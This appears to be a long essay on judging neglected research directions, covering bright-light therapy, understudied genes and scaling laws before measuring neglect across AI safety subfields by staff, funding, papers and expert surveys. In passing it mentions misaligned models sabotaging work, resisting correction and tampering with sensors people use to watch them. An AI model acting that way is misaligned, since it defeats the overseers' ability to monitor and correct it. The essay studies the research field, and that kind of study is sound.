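Even the book's main example is open to dispute. Yudkowsky points out that Japan's economy grew by 2.3 per cent immediately after its central bank began creating much more money. But a commenter on the chapter noted that during the slump of 1992 to 2007, Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4 per cent a year, not far below America's 2.0 per cent. A single policy change in one country can't settle the dispute, and outsiders who think they have found an obvious mistake often have no better evidence than this.

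### Very bright lights for winter depression

The book's best-known case concerns seasonal affective disorder, or winter depression. Yudkowsky's wife had a severe form, and using a light box for an hour a day did not help, but a stay in sunny Chile did. Yudkowsky reasoned that she might need more light, found no published study of the idea, and hung 130 LED bulbs around the house for about $600. Her symptoms mostly disappeared the following winter, and partly disappeared the winter after that, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

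Yudkowsky calls the story cherry-picked. He wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably, but expected it to work often enough to be worth trying for people with severe, treatment-resistant cases.

The book inspired a randomised trial in Germany, reported in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues, 2021). The trial assigned 30 patients to spend at least six hours a day in a very bright room at home, and 32 to sit in front of a standard light box for 30 minutes. Patients started at about 27 points on a symptom scale. After four weeks, their scores had improved by an average of 11.6 points in the bright rooms and 13.2 points with the light boxes.

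With so few patients and such varied results, the difference could easily be due to chance. The published figures are compatible with the bright rooms being anywhere from about 6 points worse to 3 points better. The study had no placebo group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have had nothing to do with light.

The trial was not a full test of the idea, either. The bulbs gave off at least 47 times as much light as a light box, but they hung much further from the patients, so less light reached their eyes at any moment than from a light box. Patients whose rooms were brighter than the median improved by 16.7 points, and the rest by 8.9. This fits Yudkowsky's hunch, but the trial didn't randomize brightness, and patients who worked harder at setting up the lamps may have differed in other ways. The trial also didn't select for people whom light boxes had failed to help, the group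 Yudkowsky had in mind.

When the study appeared in a journal, one reader of the announcement, *Paper is published*, wrote that it proved the overall point of the book. Another correctly replied that the bright rooms had only done about as well as light boxes. The book has a stronger case for a narrower claim, that a plausible and cheap idea for treating a common illness had gone untested. If a larger trial confirmed that bright rooms work as well as light boxes, they would also be useful because patients wouldn't have to sit at a desk each morning.

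Sandkühler and colleagues think nobody had run the trial before because bright light used to cost too much. Thanks to better LEDs, their equipment cost about €350. The idea was also less neglected than it looked. Earlier studies, four of them on winter depression, had put patients in brightly lit rooms at clinics, with promising results. Some sufferers had also built their own systems, such as the 90,000-lumen one that a blogger describes in Meaningness' *MORE LUX*. A recent change in tools and a few people building systems at their own expense are both encouraging signs that a neglected idea is worth pursuing. An effective altruism charity and a private donor funded the trial, which suggests that the idea may also have been neglected because nobody stood to make much money from ordinary light bulbs.

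### Genes that few people study

One treatment can't show whether neglected ideas are usually worth pursuing. Genes are a better test because geneticists have a nearly complete list of them, including those that hardly anyone studies. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* reports that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature after two decades of intensive work.

In *Too Many Roads Not Taken*, Aled Edwards and colleagues (2011) showed that sequencing the human genome had done little to change which proteins researchers studied. About three-quarters of protein research still concerned the 10% of proteins known before the sequencing, although genetic studies had linked many others to disease. Edwards and colleagues attributed much of this to tools, because researchers tended to work on proteins that already had good chemical probes. This comparison over time shows that research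 habits persisted, but it can't show that the unfamiliar proteins would have been worth the effort.

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) combined 36 data sources in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* to find out what determines how many papers are published about a gene. They trained a statistical model on 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as a gene's length and how much of its product cells make, and used it to predict the number of papers about other genes. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64. Adding the number of papers about the equivalent genes in animals and other organisms raised the correlation to 0.87.

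Many of the features that predicted how much research a gene received had once made it easy to find with older methods. The 16 per cent of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. The model also predicted NIH spending on each gene fairly well (a correlation of 0.70), and adding over 3,000 facts about links between genes and diseases barely improved those predictions.

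Popular genes do seem to matter more. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as links to human traits or harm when a mutation disables them. But they received about 13 times as much attention. If those signs tracked value and returns were logarithmic, the most-studied genes would be getting too much attention, and the next study would do more good on a neglected gene. If returns instead followed a square root, as they may in young fields, 13 times the attention would be about right for a gene 3.6 times as valuable. The signs of importance are also crude, so the ratios are only suggestive evidence of overcrowding.

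The old obstacles to studying neglected genes have partly gone. About 27 per cent of the genes had never received the equivalent of one full paper, but for 83 per cent of these, databases already held information useful for planning an experiment. One gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, but nobody followed it up until shortly before 2018. Experiments then showed that it helps keep the junctions between cells stable.

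Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that understudied genes turn up in the data but researchers leave them out when they write up the results. They examined experiments that test most of the genome at once, so nobody has to choose a gene beforehand. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a significant change in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. Those 161 were much better studied than the rest. Later papers that cited the experiments mostly showed the same preference for well-studied genes.

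This suggests that researchers had noticed the genes but hadn't studied them closely enough to reject them. Following up a gene can take years, and *Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis* warns that choosing the wrong one can be especially damaging to the researcher's career. Stoeger and colleagues found that junior scientists who had published on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to go on to run their own laboratories. Even the NIH's grants for exploratory and innovative research funded work on already well-studied genes.

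Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on less popular genes have tended to receive more citations, so an author who avoids such genes for fear of having less impact may be mistaken. But this finding covers only projects that led to a published paper. If projects on obscure genes are more likely to produce nothing, a junior scientist could be right to avoid them even though the average paper on these genes does well.

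Some genes may also be little studied because they are hard to study. In *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) compared four groups of up to 500 genes from different parts of a ranking by number of papers. Genes drawn from the less-studied half were typically about a quarter as active as the 500 most-studied and more likely to be active in only a few tissues, both of which make them harder to study with ordinary methods. They had also changed more during evolution, which suggests that mutations in them tend to do less harm, so biologists may have less reason to study them.

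By contrast, *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* looked only at genes that are highly active in the brain, and found that the ignored ones differed from the famous ones mainly in how recently they were discovered. Both results can hold if difficulty explains much of the neglect across the whole genome, while date of discovery explains more of it among genes that are easy enough to study. If so, a newcomer would do best to look for neglected directions that are about as tractable as the popular ones.

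### What outsiders do when a star dies

Researchers can neglect an approach even in a busy field if a dominant figure favours another. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent, still-active life scientists with similar subfields whose eminent scientists lived.

After a star's death, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more. The additional papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars could have blocked outsiders directly, for instance by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mostly because they expected the leader to be hard to challenge.

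This is the strongest evidence in this area that people leave good work undone because of the rewards. The timing of the deaths has little to do with how many good ideas are left, and the matched subfields show what would probably have happened without them. But highly cited work isn't necessarily valuable, and the field also lost whatever the star would have gone on to discover. The 8 per cent rise is also modest. It suggests that some opportunities were going unused, but most outsiders still didn't enter these subfields.

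### Whether anyone noticed GPT-2

Some AI researchers say their own field similarly overlooked its most important direction, even though the work was public. They recall that academics disliked GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in February 2019, and that hardly anyone noticed *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the January 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. That paper showed that a language model's errors fall smoothly and predictably as the model, its training data and the computing power grow.

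Contemporary records only partly support this. Newspapers covered GPT-2 widely because OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. OpenAI used the scaling paper's results to plan GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which it published four months after that paper. By the end of 2020 the GPT-3 paper had won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The story is more plausible for the scaling laws themselves. A team at Baidu led by Joel Hestness had reported similar regularities in 2017, and that paper is still much less famous. Both scaling papers now have many citations, but those totals don't show how much attention the papers received in their first few months.

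Researchers seem to have noticed scaling but doubted it. In the 2022 survey of language researchers described earlier, few respondents thought that scaling would be enough, and respondents overall overestimated how many of their colleagues thought so. A university researcher who did believe in scaling had little chance to act on it, because the experiments cost too much and reviewers tended to prefer new methods to bigger models. A company that could pay for the computers and sell the results had much more to gain. So academics neglected scaling partly because they doubted it, which turned out to be a mistake, and partly because pursuing it brought them little reward.

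It is also a single case, and people chose it because they know how it ended. Other AI researchers pursued unfashionable ideas for longer and achieved less. Starting in 1984, Douglas Lenat's team spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand into a system called Cyc, hoping this would lead to general intelligence, but it did not. At the time, an outsider might have struggled to distinguish Lenat's persistence from OpenAI's.

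### Counting the failures

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group only by the members that lasted. If 20 of 1,000 neglected directions became major successes, and 50 of 1,000 popular ones did, a popular direction would be two and a half times as likely to succeed. But if each neglected direction had a tenth as many researchers as each popular one, the neglected directions would produce four times as many successes per researcher. A book about the 20 neglected successes could be accurate and still include neither figure, because calculating them requires counting the failures too.

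*Functional unknomics* (Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues, 2023) came closer to such a count. The researchers picked 260 genes of unknown function that people share with fruit flies, and reduced the activity of each one in flies. For some genes, this killed the flies. Tests of the remaining genes found effects on fertility, development, movement and resistance to stress. Because the genes were chosen before the tests, the results include those that showed no effect as well as those that did. But a gene that has survived in both flies and people probably does something useful, so these were better prospects than the average obscure gene. Finding out whether they were also better prospects than familiar genes would require running the same tests on a matched set of familiar genes.

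The studies differ in what they compare and in which failures they could have seen.

| Evidence | Comparison group | Failures it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Inadequacy and Modesty*, on one patient | None | None |
| Sandkühler and colleagues | Patients with light boxes, but no placebo | Every patient who started treatment |
| Edwards and colleagues | The same proteins at an earlier date | None |
| Stoeger and colleagues | Well-studied genes | Junior scientists who published but never ran a laboratory |
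| Richardson and colleagues | Genes that the same experiments found and the authors named | Genes dropped at the writing stage, but not failed follow-ups |
| Eswaran and colleagues | Genes with more papers | None |
| Rocha and colleagues | Not a test of neglected against popular genes | Every gene on the list |
| Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin | Similar subfields whose stars lived | Published papers that few people cited |
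| The story of GPT-2 and scaling | None | None |

Most of this evidence is about why people avoid a direction, which is easier to study than what would have happened if they had entered it. The star-scientist study comes closest to showing what would have happened, but it concerns new approaches in fields that were already popular. A funder could measure this more directly by listing neglected and popular directions in advance, giving small grants to a random sample of each, and reporting the outcome of every grant.

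## How neglected directions are identified in AI safety

Nobody seems to have run a trial like that in AI safety. People looking for neglected directions mostly count what is easy to find, such as staff, grants or papers, or ask experts where more work would help. These methods measure slightly different things, so a direction can look neglected by one and fairly busy by another.

### Counting people

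*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work in the field. Its author searched for AI safety organisations, then guessed the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. The guesses add up to about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from the same author's 2022 estimates of 300 and 100.

The Effective Altruism Forum version of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists each technical organisation with its area. The organisations still open in 2025 divide roughly as follows.

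| Area | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Mixed or hard to classify | 200 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Eight other areas | 30 |

Someone looking for neglected work would start near the bottom, where the areas include AI control, multi-agent alignment and agent foundations. AI control means getting useful work out of models that may be misaligned while preventing them from sabotaging it. Multi-agent alignment deals with risks that arise when AI systems interact. Agent foundations is the theoretical work on goals and agency described earlier.

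But the analysis assigns each organisation to a single area. It puts all 40 people it counts at Anthropic under interpretability and all 30 at Google DeepMind in the mixed group, which holds about a third of the field. If even one in twenty people in the mixed group worked on multi-agent problems, that area would have 21 people instead of 11.

The count also covers only organisations that the author recognised as doing AI safety. A reader who works on technical safety in academia objected that many people do safety work without calling it that. Another noticed that the author had revised the figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. The author may also have overcounted some organisations. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant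 topics.

The omissions probably don't affect every direction equally. Interpretability has its own start-ups and non-profits, which are easy to find. A direction whose researchers mostly work in ordinary computer science or economics departments will seem to have fewer researchers than it does.

### Counting money

*Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* sorts Open Philanthropy's grants by research area. Its author spent a few hours on the grant database and classified most grants from their names alone. The analysis found $28 million of technical safety grants in 2024, of which 68 per cent went to evaluations and benchmarks. Funding for other technical safety research fell from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024.

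Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks, so one decision about which call to run shaped the whole year's breakdown. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence that the field's largest funder had lost interest in most of technical safety. *New roles on my team*, a hiring notice from the head of Open Philanthropy's technical safety team, also says that the team was severely short of staff and could readily double its grants with more people. A small total for a direction may only show that nobody had time to look at it.

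The total also depends on what counts as technical safety. Coefficient Giving's totals for 2024 are $46 million for technical safety research alone and $168 million with security and fieldbuilding included. The $28 million figure predates the end of the year, which may explain part of the gap, but the choice of category can change the total severalfold. Funding figures for two directions are therefore comparable only if they use the same category.

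Newer grants have made the 2024 breakdown out of date. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the technical team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. In 2026, Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped pioneer AI control. That one recommendation is more than six times what the analysis projected for all technical work outside evaluations in 2024.

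Even an accurate breakdown of funding would rank directions differently from a head count. Suppose a theorist costs $150,000 a year and an experimental researcher costs $450,000 because of the computing power they need. On the same budget, a theoretical direction would have three times as many people as an experimental one. Whether it is more crowded depends on whether people or computing power limit its progress.

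### Counting papers

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Their study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is titled *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They assigned each paper to the one area that fitted it best.

| Area | Papers |
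|---|---|
| Improving human feedback used in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

Besides the count, Delaney and colleagues asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does well on this test because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people. Companies will presumably keep paying for it whatever outsiders do.

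Three areas had few papers and were judged unlikely to give companies much more reason to pursue them later: multi-agent safety, safety by design (for example, systems that come with formal proofs of how they will behave) and model organisms (small, deliberately misaligned models built for study). AI control wasn't among them, although it had no papers either. The incentive analysis therefore distinguished AI control from another area with no papers, which the paper count alone could not do. It also gives newcomers a better idea of whether somebody else will do the work anyway, which is what they need to know, but it is still a prediction based on judgement.

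The data are less precise than they appear in the table. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* originally included only 61 papers because an error in the code had left out 19 relevant ones, almost a quarter of the corrected total. When Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the study on LessWrong, a reader checked the entries in a familiar area and assumed from them that all the data were fairly noisy. The numbers are so small that moving two or three papers to another category would change the order of the lower half of the table. The count also gives minor and major papers equal weight.

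Delaney and colleagues warn that their paper can't identify promising funding opportunities on its own. It covers only three companies, so an area missing from it may be active in universities. It also leaves out research on systems that companies have already released. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) focuses on those systems and reports that outsiders who want to study how people use them need access from the companies, and probably legal protection from liability. A lack of outside papers on a problem like this may mean that researchers can't get the data.

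### Listing research agendas

Arb Research's yearly review combines several of these counts. For the 2025 edition, it went through the year's preprints on alignment, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and organised about 800 links by research agenda. The entry on attacking current models to see what they do has 57 outputs, the most of any, while the entry on Scientist AI, an attempt to build powerful models that predict the world but do not act in it, has two.

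The review can also show which problems few agendas address, even if those agendas are not small. Arb Research lists 24 agendas that might help with specifying human values, and only six that address corrigibility, the problem of getting an AI to accept being corrected or shut down. These counts could help a newcomer who cares about a particular problem and is flexible about the method. But they give an agenda with one researcher the same weight as one with a hundred, so the six corrigibility agendas could easily involve more people than the 24 on human values.

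Estimates of how many people work on a research direction are often too wide to rank small directions by neglectedness. Arb Research gives a range of 2 to 20 people for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones. The two ends of that range are two points apart on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that one small theory group had between one and ten people, and a member replied that the right number was two. The member also disagreed with the review about which problems the group's work might help to solve.

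Entries on obscure directions are probably the least reliable, since fewer readers know enough to correct them. One 2025 entry covers the company AE Studio's attempt to find and test overlooked alignment ideas. A commenter from AE Studio pointed out that the links to its three outputs worked but the titles seemed to be invented, and that a critique listed beside them didn't exist. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible. Arb Research has documented how it used language models, and says people wrote the review itself.

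The review leaves out policy and misuse but includes the training that AI companies use to make their models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It estimates that more than 500 people work on this training "in some sense", nearly as many as the field growth analysis found in all of technical safety.

### Asking experts

IAPS has also surveyed researchers directly. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 rated at least one. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise. For each area, they rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

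- Solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage (importance).
- An extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress (tractability).

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. The highest went to predicting how abilities emerge as models grow, with

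$$5.00\times4.25=21.25$$

Only three people rated this area's importance, and only four its tractability. If one of the three importance ratings had been 3 instead of 5, the area's score would have dropped to 18.4, below the scores of the next four areas. Monitoring AI agents ranked fourth with a score of 19.7, based on nine ratings on each question, and is probably a safer choice. The survey collected about five ratings per area on average, and O'Brien and colleagues say readers should treat the results as directional.

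O'Brien and colleagues also excluded areas with two or fewer ratings on either question. This is statistically sensible, but an area that hardly anyone works on will have few experts to rate it, so some of the most neglected areas may have been left out of the ranking for that reason alone. The researchers tried to reduce the problem by contacting 45 more experts in the categories with the fewest responses.

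Neither survey question asks how much work an area already receives. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but evaluations had just received about two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's technical grants. A well-funded direction may still deserve more, so the scores and the grants could both be right, but the survey identifies promising directions more than neglected ones.

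Combining the survey with a head count would be difficult. Multiplying promise by neglectedness would produce a ranking that depended almost entirely on the head counts, because the five highest survey scores differ by only 11 per cent, whereas the staff counts above differ more than tenfold. The experts may see larger differences in value than a five-point scale lets them express.

Experts in the survey rated eight areas as highly important but unlikely to make much progress with $10 million in two years, which suggests one possible reason for neglect. These areas included protecting the files that contain a trained model and getting a model to reveal what it knows. A small donor may be right to avoid them, but a large funder could have an opportunity there.

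### One analyst's view of the landscape

Rethink Priorities commissioned Dickens, an independent-minded effective altruist researcher, to look for neglected work across AI safety and governance. According to Rethink Priorities' summary, the report reviews 34 areas and identifies 77 organisations. Dickens describes a narrower project that covered only two broad areas in detail, advocacy about the existential risks of AI and ways to make advanced AI go well for animals. Dickens had no background in policy and spent three months on the project, including only an hour on some topics.

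Dickens's main finding is that too few people try to get safety policies adopted, for example by drafting laws or briefing politicians. According to quick estimates in the summary, this work receives less than 10 per cent as much funding as research. Dickens also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. But Dickens made no serious attempt to measure the volume of work and chose to look at advocacy partly because it already seemed neglected, so the neglect was partly a premise of the report.

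The field growth analysis provides a partial check on Dickens's claim that advocacy is a smaller activity than research, and the claim holds up. The organisations it labels as advocacy have 79 staff, compared with 161 at those labelled as research and 223 at those labelled as governance. Researchers therefore outnumber advocates by two to one, or by about five to one if everyone under governance counts as a researcher. Many of them shouldn't, because that label includes regulators such as the European AI Office.

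Whether advocacy is a good opportunity depends much more on judgement. Dickens assumes that advanced AI may arrive soon, which favours work with quick results. Dickens also argues that advocacy is unlikely to backfire, partly because peaceful protests have tended to increase public support for their causes, though this is indirect evidence about talking to politicians. Some people whom Dickens respects think that advocacy backfires by default, and Dickens admits to not understanding why. Their reasons matter a great deal, because if knowledgeable people avoid a direction for the same specific reason, they may have rejected it rather than overlooked it.

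Dickens's report says very little about which technical directions are neglected. Dickens skipped them because others had more expertise and several funders were already looking for gaps there.

More recent writers see different gaps in advocacy. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations, mostly with similar tactics, and that employees of AI companies may soon have a great deal of money to give them. Leicht worries that too much money in too few organisations would provoke a backlash. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* suggests that wealthy donors already fund most of the obvious opportunities, but some partisan groups and candidates can't accept certain institutional money and need small donors. If they are right, another dollar may do less good at an existing organisation than at a new one with different tactics.

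### How the largest funder looks for gaps

According to MATS, trainees who assess possible projects for Coefficient Giving on importance, neglectedness and tractability also interview outside experts, and may then try to interest potential grantees in important neglected work. The experts may know about failed attempts and unannounced projects that published counts leave out.

Coefficient Giving also closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance in January 2026 to move staff from judging proposals to looking for gaps. In September, it invited founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations through *Project Tailwind*, and offered a bounty for successful referrals. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project provides up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation.

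Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists ideas for founders, and behind each idea is at least one grantmaker who has studied the problem and would like to pay for work on it. The list is far from complete, and people may already be working on some of the ideas. In Oesterheld's terms, it shows where more resources would let promising work go ahead, which is the meaning of neglectedness that matters most. It is also unusually useful to founders because the organisation that identified the gaps will consider funding work to fill them.

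Coefficient Giving's published list is weak evidence about anything except its own opinion, because the ideas come from its grantmakers. An open call would collect ideas from outsiders, some of whom know things the grantmakers don't. Coefficient Giving says it would be glad to fund initiatives that aren't on the list and that the best founders will bring their own conviction, but an applicant who wants money may still prefer a listed idea to a better one of their own.

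Funders' favourites aren't always neglected by other measures. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025) lists jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment among its favourites, but attacking current models was the busiest entry in Arb Research's review for that year. The Alignment Project deliberately chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates. A newcomer has better evidence when an idea appears on both funders' lists than when it appears on only one, provided the funders didn't consult the same people.

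### One direction measured several ways

Multi-agent safety appears in several of these sources, so we can use it to check how well the methods agree. The table compares it with interpretability. The narrow version of multi-agent safety includes only Arb Research's two entries on theory and tools for aligning multiple AIs, while the broad version includes all six entries in the section Arb Research calls "multi-agent first".

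| What the method counts | Interpretability | Multi-agent safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at AI safety organisations, 2025 | 122 | 11 | 11 to 1 |
| Papers from three AI companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | 19 | 0 | – |
| Outputs in Arb Research's 2025 review, narrow version | 202 | 24 | 8 to 1 |
| Outputs in Arb Research's 2025 review, broad version | 202 | 62 | 3 to 1 |

Multi-agent safety is smaller than interpretability by every method, but the size of the gap varies. If the two directions were equally valuable and returns were logarithmic, a newcomer would do 11 times as much good in multi-agent safety based on the head count, but only about three times as much based on the broad count of outputs. With square-root returns, the newcomer would do between 1.8 and 3.3 times as much good there. Interpretability would not have to be much more valuable to cancel out that advantage.

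The broad version adds work on fitting AI to human institutions, deriving its values from something like a social contract, respecting different cultures, and aligning whole economic or cultural systems. Most of this has little to do with whether two AI agents might secretly cooperate against their users, so someone interested in that question should use the narrow version or an even narrower one. But anyone who argues that multi-agent safety is important because AI could disrupt entire economies is appealing to the value of the broad version, and should count its 62 outputs as well.

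The same choice affects the zero in the company data. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers specifically about multi-agent safety, but they note that companies, particularly DeepMind, had published papers on how multiple agents interact in general. Some of that work might help with safety even though that wasn't its purpose. If a newcomer could build on years of relevant results, it would be strange to call the direction untouched.

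With the narrow boundary, the relative size of multi-agent safety also depends on how finely the other directions are divided. It has 24 outputs, about an eighth as many as interpretability but over half as many as sparse coding, which has 44. The comparison with sparse coding is more useful for a newcomer choosing between two specific techniques.

The experts whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed rated research on multi-agent interactions consistently highly, and the survey report recommends funding places to test such systems within two years. High ratings and few researchers could mean that the direction is good but unrewarded, which would fit Delaney and colleagues' analysis of companies' incentives. However, respondents could rate areas they had chosen as their own expertise, so the high scores may come largely from people who already do this work. High scores from specialists in interpretability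 would be more persuasive.

These sources are also less independent than they seem. Both the survey and the count of company papers come from IAPS, and both use categories taken partly from Anwar and colleagues' 2024 overview of the problems in making language models safe. If that overview had divided the field differently, multi-agent safety might not have stood out in either.

### What all the counts miss

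Companies don't publish everything they learn about safety. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may want to keep results from competitors or foreign governments, or may not want to spend time writing papers. Leaving out this unpublished work can change how directions rank, as well as the total amount of research counted. Interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, but some research on resisting attacks could help attackers. A direction with such risks will look more neglected than it is, and a newcomer may spend a year rediscovering something a company already knows. Asking a few employees might help, though they may not be free to answer.

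Counts of staff and papers also leave out money that has been committed but not yet spent. The field growth analysis put Redwood Research at ten people. If a researcher there costs $500,000 a year, including computing power, the money that Coefficient Giving recommended in 2026 would pay for about 70 people in each of the next two years. Someone who saw only the earlier count of 11 people in AI control might start working on it just as it stopped being a small field. Most of the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 also probably won't lead to published research until at least 2027.

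Counts of people and papers go out of date quickly even without such large grants. In the field growth analysis, technical staff grew by about 21 per cent a year, so a two-year-old total would be about a third too low. Small directions can grow or shrink much faster. The list has 18 people in agent foundations if it includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical work, which ended in 2024, and eight if it doesn't. Arb Research has considered updating its review continuously, which would help with published work but not with staff whom a grantee has yet to hire.

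The people who make these maps also tend to know and like some parts of the field more than others. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), written by a postdoctoral researcher, says it is probably biased towards the areas its author has most experience with. Such a taxonomy may list an unfamiliar direction as one entry and split a familiar one into five, each of which will then appear to contain less work. The bias needn't be deliberate, and it is hard to remove because people who know a direction well enough to judge it have usually chosen to work on it. O'Brien and colleagues could have asked experts to rate only areas other than their own, but those raters would have known less about what they were rating. Collecting ratings from both insiders and outsiders, and publishing them separately, would at least show which directions are rated highly by people who don't work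 on them.

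## Has AI safety crowded onto easy problems?

Counts of staff and papers show which problems people in AI safety work on, but not why. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that most of them have drifted to problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not solving them would help people survive advanced AI. Wentworth, a theorist, mostly takes the crowding as given and tries to explain it from four premises.

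1. The hardest problems in alignment give researchers little feedback, so it can take years to find out whether an idea is any good.
2. Most people who try these problems get nowhere, and then switch to something else or lose their funding.
3. People who choose easier problems soon have results to show, so they carry on and funders keep paying them.
4. The people who stay shape what newcomers hear and whom the field recruits, so newcomers learn to value the easier problems too.

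If all four are true, the field will drift towards easy problems without anyone intending it.

Wentworth gives the example of two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on having AI models debate each other, gets some small results and keeps going. Other people can easily see Bob's results, but measuring whether they make anyone safer is very hard.

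This effect could be large. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and each year half of those on the hard problem and a tenth of those on the easy one leave. After three years, about 6 people remain on the hard problem and 36 on the easy one, so 85 per cent of those left work on the easy problem. But Wentworth acknowledges that selection favours easy work even when it is the right work, so the model can explain crowding but can't show that it is a mistake.

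Some people never try the hard problem. A third newcomer, Carol, realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to watch it, and wonders how to manage without trusting them. She sees no way to begin and within seconds goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, for example by saying that future AI systems will do the hard part. Wentworth suspects that something similar happens in companies, where a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI will prefer a safety expert whose theory allows racing.

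### Whether the premises hold

Few critics dispute that the hardest problems give little feedback, and some are wary of them for that reason. One commenter on Wentworth's post cited a warning by Connor Leahy, who also works on AI safety, that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. A theorist could spend years on elegant mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. Wentworth replies that some people, especially physicists, see ways to approach the hard problems almost immediately, and Wentworth would recruit more such people. But they may not make progress with those approaches, and Wentworth's evidence is mostly personal experience and one theory conference.

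Another commenter pointed out that Einstein needed about ten years to turn a first inkling into a theory. But we remember Einstein because the theory worked, and in the ninth year a funder might have struggled to tell him from someone who was lost. A third commenter raised this problem but had no solution.

The second premise depends on whether people like Alice are right to give up. One critic thought Wentworth was far too confident that eliciting latent knowledge was hopeless for Alice and that Bob's work on debate was leading nowhere. The known theoretical objections don't rule out an imperfect combination of methods, and people often fail because they stop at the first obstacle. This reasoning supports Bob's work, but it also partly supports Wentworth, because it suggests that people give up on hard problems too soon.

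Reports conflict about what researchers actually do. One person who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety said that the vast majority were doing comfortable work with visible results. Another thought that about 90 per cent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem, but admitted that these researchers were clustered around a few well-regarded organisations. The two may also have had different ideas of what counts as useful, so more anecdotes like these wouldn't settle the matter.

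Theory may also have lost people for a reason that Wentworth's post doesn't mention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered the theoretical study of agents. One theorist recalled that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. If so, the shortage of theorists partly reflects one organisation's judgement, which many others copied.

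The third premise, that visible results bring rewards, has the most support. In the gem experiment described earlier, people explored less when they could already see a decent prize. A representative of MATS wrote in 2024 that funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms. But a later reviewer of Wentworth's post thinks that much of what it calls searching under the streetlight is rightly prioritising tractable problems. Suppose solving the hard problem would be ten times as valuable, but a year of work is a hundred times as likely to solve the easy one. A year spent on the easy problem then has ten times the expected value.

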